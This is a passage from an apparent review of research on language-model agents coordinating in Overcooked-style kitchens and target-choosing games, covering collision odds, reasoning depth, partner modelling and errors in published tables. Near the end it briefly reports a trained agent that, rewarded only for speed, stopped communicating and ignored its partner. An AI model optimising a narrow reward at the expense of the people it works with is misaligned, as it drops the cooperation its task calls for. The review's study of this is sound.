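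The results table also has no row for a single agent cooking alone, so readers cannot tell whether a plain pair's 2.41 dishes are more than one agent would have made.

### Why two copies choose the same station

Adding a second agent can make performance worse, as Yuan and colleagues show with DivvyBench, a simpler test that reduces coordination to choosing a target. Two agents see the same eight targets, such as coloured balls, and have ten steps to collect them all. They choose at the same time and can't send messages. In the competitive version, an agent gets a ball only if its partner reaches for a different one. A lone agent would take one ball per step and always finish in eight steps, but two plain agents finished within ten steps in only 40.7% of games.

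Some of these collisions are unavoidable if the agents really are alike. Suppose both choose among *K* targets with the same probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_K, and neither sees the other's choice. The chance that they pick the same target is

P(same) = p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²

This sum is smallest when all the probabilities are equal, and it is then 1/K. So

P(different) ≤ 1 − 1/K

With two free stations, two such agents will choose different ones at most half the time. With eight balls the limit is 7/8, which sounds high, but the agents have to avoid each other again at every step. To clear the table in four steps, they must choose differently with eight, six, four and two balls left, and the chance of that is at most

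7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27

Agents that favour the same station do worse than the limit. If both go for the pot 90% of the time and the chopping board 10% of the time, they choose different stations in only 18% of cases. If the model always gives its most likely answer, both agents always choose the same station.

More randomness brings them closer to the limit but makes it harder for them to meet when they need to. DivvyBench also has a cooperative version, in which a ball is so heavy that both agents must reach for it together. Plain agents finished 96.7% of those games, because their habit of making the same choice now helped them. Classic ToM finished more of the competitive games than plain agents did (72.7%) but fewer of the cooperative ones (86.7%). Theory of Scene finished at least 99% of both.

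Predicting the partner's choice does not reliably prevent two copies of the same model from choosing the same target, because both make the same prediction. If each agent expects the other to take the red ball, both may take the blue one. Classic ToM correctly predicted the partner's target more than 90% of the time in the cooperative games, where plain agents managed without predictions, but only about 30% of the time in the competitive games.

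Labels can overcome the limit by giving the agents a reason to choose differently. Yuan and colleagues tested this using Theory of Scene with the randomness turned off. When both agents had the same description, they finished 0.7% of the competitive games. Calling them A0 and A1 raised this to 92.7%, and calling them Leader and Follower raised it to 100%. But the agents also have to reason about what the label implies. In the version with coloured balls, plain agents called Leader and Follower never finished a game with the randomness turned off.

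The limit applies less strictly to a kitchen. Two cooks may start with nearly the same view, but they soon hold different items, and then even identical reasoning can lead them to different stations. A collision also delays them by only a step, and they can still finish the dish.

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) used a guessing game to test whether telling agents that their partner is a copy solves the problem. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, but she and Bob have not agreed on what the light means. She can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which leaves the pair with 5 points if he then guesses correctly.

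Gemini 3 Pro always used the light to mean a cat, so it did well when paired with itself, but in one game its partner GPT-5.2 took the light to mean a dog. As Alice, GPT-5.2 normally removed the wall about 75% of the time. When Hayler and colleagues told it that Bob was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the light whichever animal it saw. It had become more confident in a shared convention that didn't exist. Collab-Overcooked avoids this problem because its agents write to each other in English, and they need no prior agreement to understand "pick up a pumpkin".

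### Who goes first at the pot

A pair can also avoid collisions if the agents reason to different depths. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested three depths in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*. A depth-0 agent ignores what its partner might do next. A depth-1 agent assumes its partner is at depth 0, predicts its partner's next action and picks an action that fits. A depth-2 agent does the same but assumes its partner is at depth 1.

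The agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B and had 100 steps to make and deliver onion soup in a symmetrical version of Cramped Room, with one pot, two onion dispensers and two plate dispensers. They couldn't send messages. The table gives the average number of steps over 30 games, counting each failed game as 100.

| Depths of the two agents | Steps | Steps with seats swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 100.0 | – |
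| 1 and 1 | 96.4 | – |
| 2 and 2 | 83.5 | – |
| 0 and 2 | 95.0 | 99.1 |
| 0 and 1 | 44.2 | 43.8 |
| 1 and 2 | 48.9 | 51.0 |

Every pair of identical agents did badly. When both cooks want the square in front of the pot, two depth-0 agents walk towards it and block each other, while two depth-1 agents each expect the other to go, so both wait. A depth-0 agent and a depth-1 agent get through because the first goes and the second waits. A depth-2 agent expects its partner to wait, so it goes, and if its partner is a depth-0 agent they block each other. More reasoning about the partner is therefore not always better, because a pair needs one agent that goes and one that gives way.

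In the ordinary Cramped Room, a lone cook can deliver a soup in 39 steps. Even in the good pairs, a second cook seems to have saved little or no time, though the comparison is rough because distances differ in the symmetrical version. This kitchen mostly tests whether two agents can keep out of each other's way.

Mu and colleagues found the same pattern in a game with no kitchen. Two agents choose A or B in each of 15 rounds and get 5 points whenever their choices differ. Choosing at random would earn 37.5 points on average. When the agents could see only their partner's previous choice, well-matched pairs earned the maximum of 75 and badly matched pairs earned 0. The researchers started every game with the agents making the same choice, and the badly matched pairs kept making the same choice as each other in every round.

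Yuan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In competitive DivvyBench, two plain agents finished 40.7% of games, and two Classic ToM agents finished 72.7%. A plain agent in the first seat and a Classic ToM agent in the second finished 97.3%, compared with 74.0% when they swapped seats. A single score for each agent would not predict these results, because they depend on both the pairing and the seat each agent takes.

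Mu and colleagues' remedy is an agent that learns its partner's depth during the game. It predicts the partner's next move at all three depths and records which predictions are correct. One version always uses the depth with the fewest mistakes so far. The other makes a weighted random choice among the depths and multiplies a depth's weight by about 0.37 each time its prediction is wrong, so reliable depths soon become the most likely choice.

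In the kitchen, the first version took between 44 and 52 steps with fixed-depth partners, and the second took between 46 and 58. Each took about 51 steps with a copy of itself. In the game of A and B, however, two copies of the first version scored 0, presumably because they kept adapting in the same way at the same time. Two copies of the second version scored 68 when they could see only the previous choice, so some randomness helped in this case.

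Mu and colleagues also tested the agents with a wider mix of partners, including two that don't use a language model. The first adaptive version averaged 48.1 steps, compared with 56 to 65 for the fixed-depth agents. An agent trained by trial and error, with no explicit model of its partner's reasoning, averaged 49.1. Adapting therefore helped the language models but gave them hardly any advantage over the agent trained by trial and error.

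### Twelve partners in a burrito kitchen

Partners also differ in which jobs they favour. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, used a version of Overcooked in which the cooks make steak and mushroom burritos. They trained 12 partners by trial and error, with extra rewards or penalties for particular jobs. Four partners differ in their preference for plating food and washing plates (logistics), four for chopping ingredients and cooking rice (cooking), and four for fetching mushrooms and rice (sourcing). A partner may favour one of its group's jobs and avoid the other.

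Their agent continually estimates which job its partner is doing. It calculates how likely the partner's recent moves would be if the partner were doing each possible job, then updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs from evidence. If the estimate has been stable and confident but the partner's moves become very unlikely under it, the agent drops its current job and asks the language model for a new plan.

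Each game lasts 2,400 steps. The table gives the average reward for each group of partners in two layouts, based on five games with each partner. Goel's agent and the two other language-model agents in the table can't send messages. TALENTS is a trained agent that doesn't use a language model.

| Agent | Open: logistics | Open: cooking | Open: sourcing | Ring: logistics | Ring: cooking | Ring: sourcing |
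|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel's agent, with GPT-4o | 1533 | 337 | 1420 | 663 | 231 | 506 |
| ProAgent | 732 | 388 | 549 | 313 | 161 | 271 |
| Hypothetical Minds | 608 | 369 | 480 | 388 | 188 | 275 |
| TALENTS | 1212 | 398 | 1101 | 1019 | 935 | 1237 |

In the open layout, Goel's agent earned over four times as much with the logistics partners as with the cooking partners. Replacing it with ProAgent, with the same logistics partners, cut the reward by only about half. The choice of partner therefore mattered more than the choice of agent, partly because the cooking partners were less productive in that layout whichever agent they worked with. A low score with them does not necessarily show a failure to cooperate.

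The ranking of the agents changes too. With GPT-4o, the new agent trails both ProAgent and Hypothetical Minds in the open layout with the cooking partners, although Goel and colleagues write that it outperforms both in every layout. The gap is small compared with the variation between games, but a researcher who had tested only those four partners would have had no reason to prefer the new agent. Using GPT-5.2 instead raised its reward with those partners to 395, just above ProAgent's, and slightly lowered it with the other two groups.

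All the language-model agents did poorly in Forced Coordination, with average rewards ranging from 0 to 45. Learning to track a partner therefore helped them little in the one layout that required it.

The most useful part of the study is Goel and colleagues' belief-action gap, the share of decisions at which an agent has correctly identified its partner's job but still chooses or continues a job that doesn't fit. In the open layout, ProAgent identified its partner's job 78% of the time and Goel's agent 79%. But ProAgent's gap was 41%, compared with 20% for Goel's agent, and it duplicated its partner's job twice as often. Knowing what a partner is doing is evidently not enough if the agent doesn't change its own plans, which may also be why theory-of-mind prompts had such mixed effects in *Beyond Task Success*.

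Goel and colleagues tested the two uses of the estimate separately with the logistics partners in the open layout. The agent earned a reward of 1080 with neither use, 1190 with only the estimate added to the prompt, 1405 with only interruptions allowed, and 1533 with both. In the ring layout with sourcing partners, however, the agent earned less with both (506) than with neither (607).

The full agent interrupted itself only twice per game in the open layout with logistics partners. That is a surprisingly small intervention for a gain of 343 points over the version that couldn't interrupt itself, and results varied by around 400 points from game to game. Replanning every ten steps achieved nearly the same reward, 1490, so the stronger claim is about efficiency. (Replanning every ten steps should mean 240 replans in 2,400 steps, but the published count is 43, so it probably leaves some out.)

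### Anxious and independent partners

Human partners vary in temperament as well as in the jobs they prefer. *CollabBench* (2026) simulates this variation with language models that play as particular kinds of people. The researchers first had models play with low, medium or high levels of five standard personality traits. They then grouped similar stretches of play, had a model summarise each group as a player profile, and kept the profiles that produced the most consistent behaviour. For example, one kind of player hesitates and keeps checking its work, while another does its own jobs without waiting for anyone.

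The cooking part of the benchmark uses the five original Overcooked layouts, with 15 profiles for each, and lets the agents send messages. In a preliminary comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1 playing both cooks, the average score was 23.1% lower when one cook had a personality than when both played normally. This shows that varied partners make the task harder, but not that the other agent cooperated any worse, because a cook who hesitates before every action would deliver less soup with any partner.

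In the main test, DeepSeek-V3.1 always plays the simulated person, and different models play its partner. The published averages for the partner models don't match their scores on the separate layouts, so the last column gives averages recalculated from those scores.

| Model | First seat | Second seat, published | Second seat, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 135.2 | 137.1 | 125.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 136.5 | 136.8 | 131.2 |
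| Qwen2.5-72B | 135.5 | 114.1 | 120.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.9 | 85.9 | 83.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training | 99.2 | 102.4 | 101.3 |

In the first seat, three models of very different ability scored within two points of one another. One likely reason is that they all had the same partner, whose pace limited their scores. The seat also mattered for Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 284 in Asymmetric Advantages in the first seat and 220 in the second. This layout accounts for most of the difference between its two averages.

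The scores for the separate layouts contain another apparent error. They put Cramped Room at about 40 points for the larger models and Forced Coordination at between 67 and 109, although Cramped Room usually scores higher. *CollabBench*'s own case study treats Forced Coordination as the hardest cooking layout, so the two labels are probably swapped.

*CollabBench* also has a language model rate each agent from 0 to 5 for helpfulness, trustworthiness and empathy. In the first seat, GPT-5.2 scored 1.6 for helpfulness and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.1 beat GPT-5.2 on five of the six cooking ratings, but it was also the judge, and a model may prefer its own style. Human judges need to check these ratings before they can be used to rank models with such close scores.

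The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for both its results and the quality of its interaction, which raised its cooking score by 14% in the first seat. In a separate household task, where two agents search for objects, they tested what each reward contributed. An agent rewarded only for finishing quickly became faster, but it gradually stopped communicating and played as if it were alone. The score alone would not show this change when cooperation is optional.

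In the case study from Forced Coordination, the agent keeps passing onions to an anxious player until the counter is full. This leaves no room for a dish, so the player can't take the next step and the game stalls. Each hand-off was correct when the agent made it, but the agent didn't consider the space its partner would need next. DeepSeek-V3.1 played both sides, and the player sent messages throughout. Repeating the game with a calmer partner would show whether the player's anxiety contributed to the mistake.
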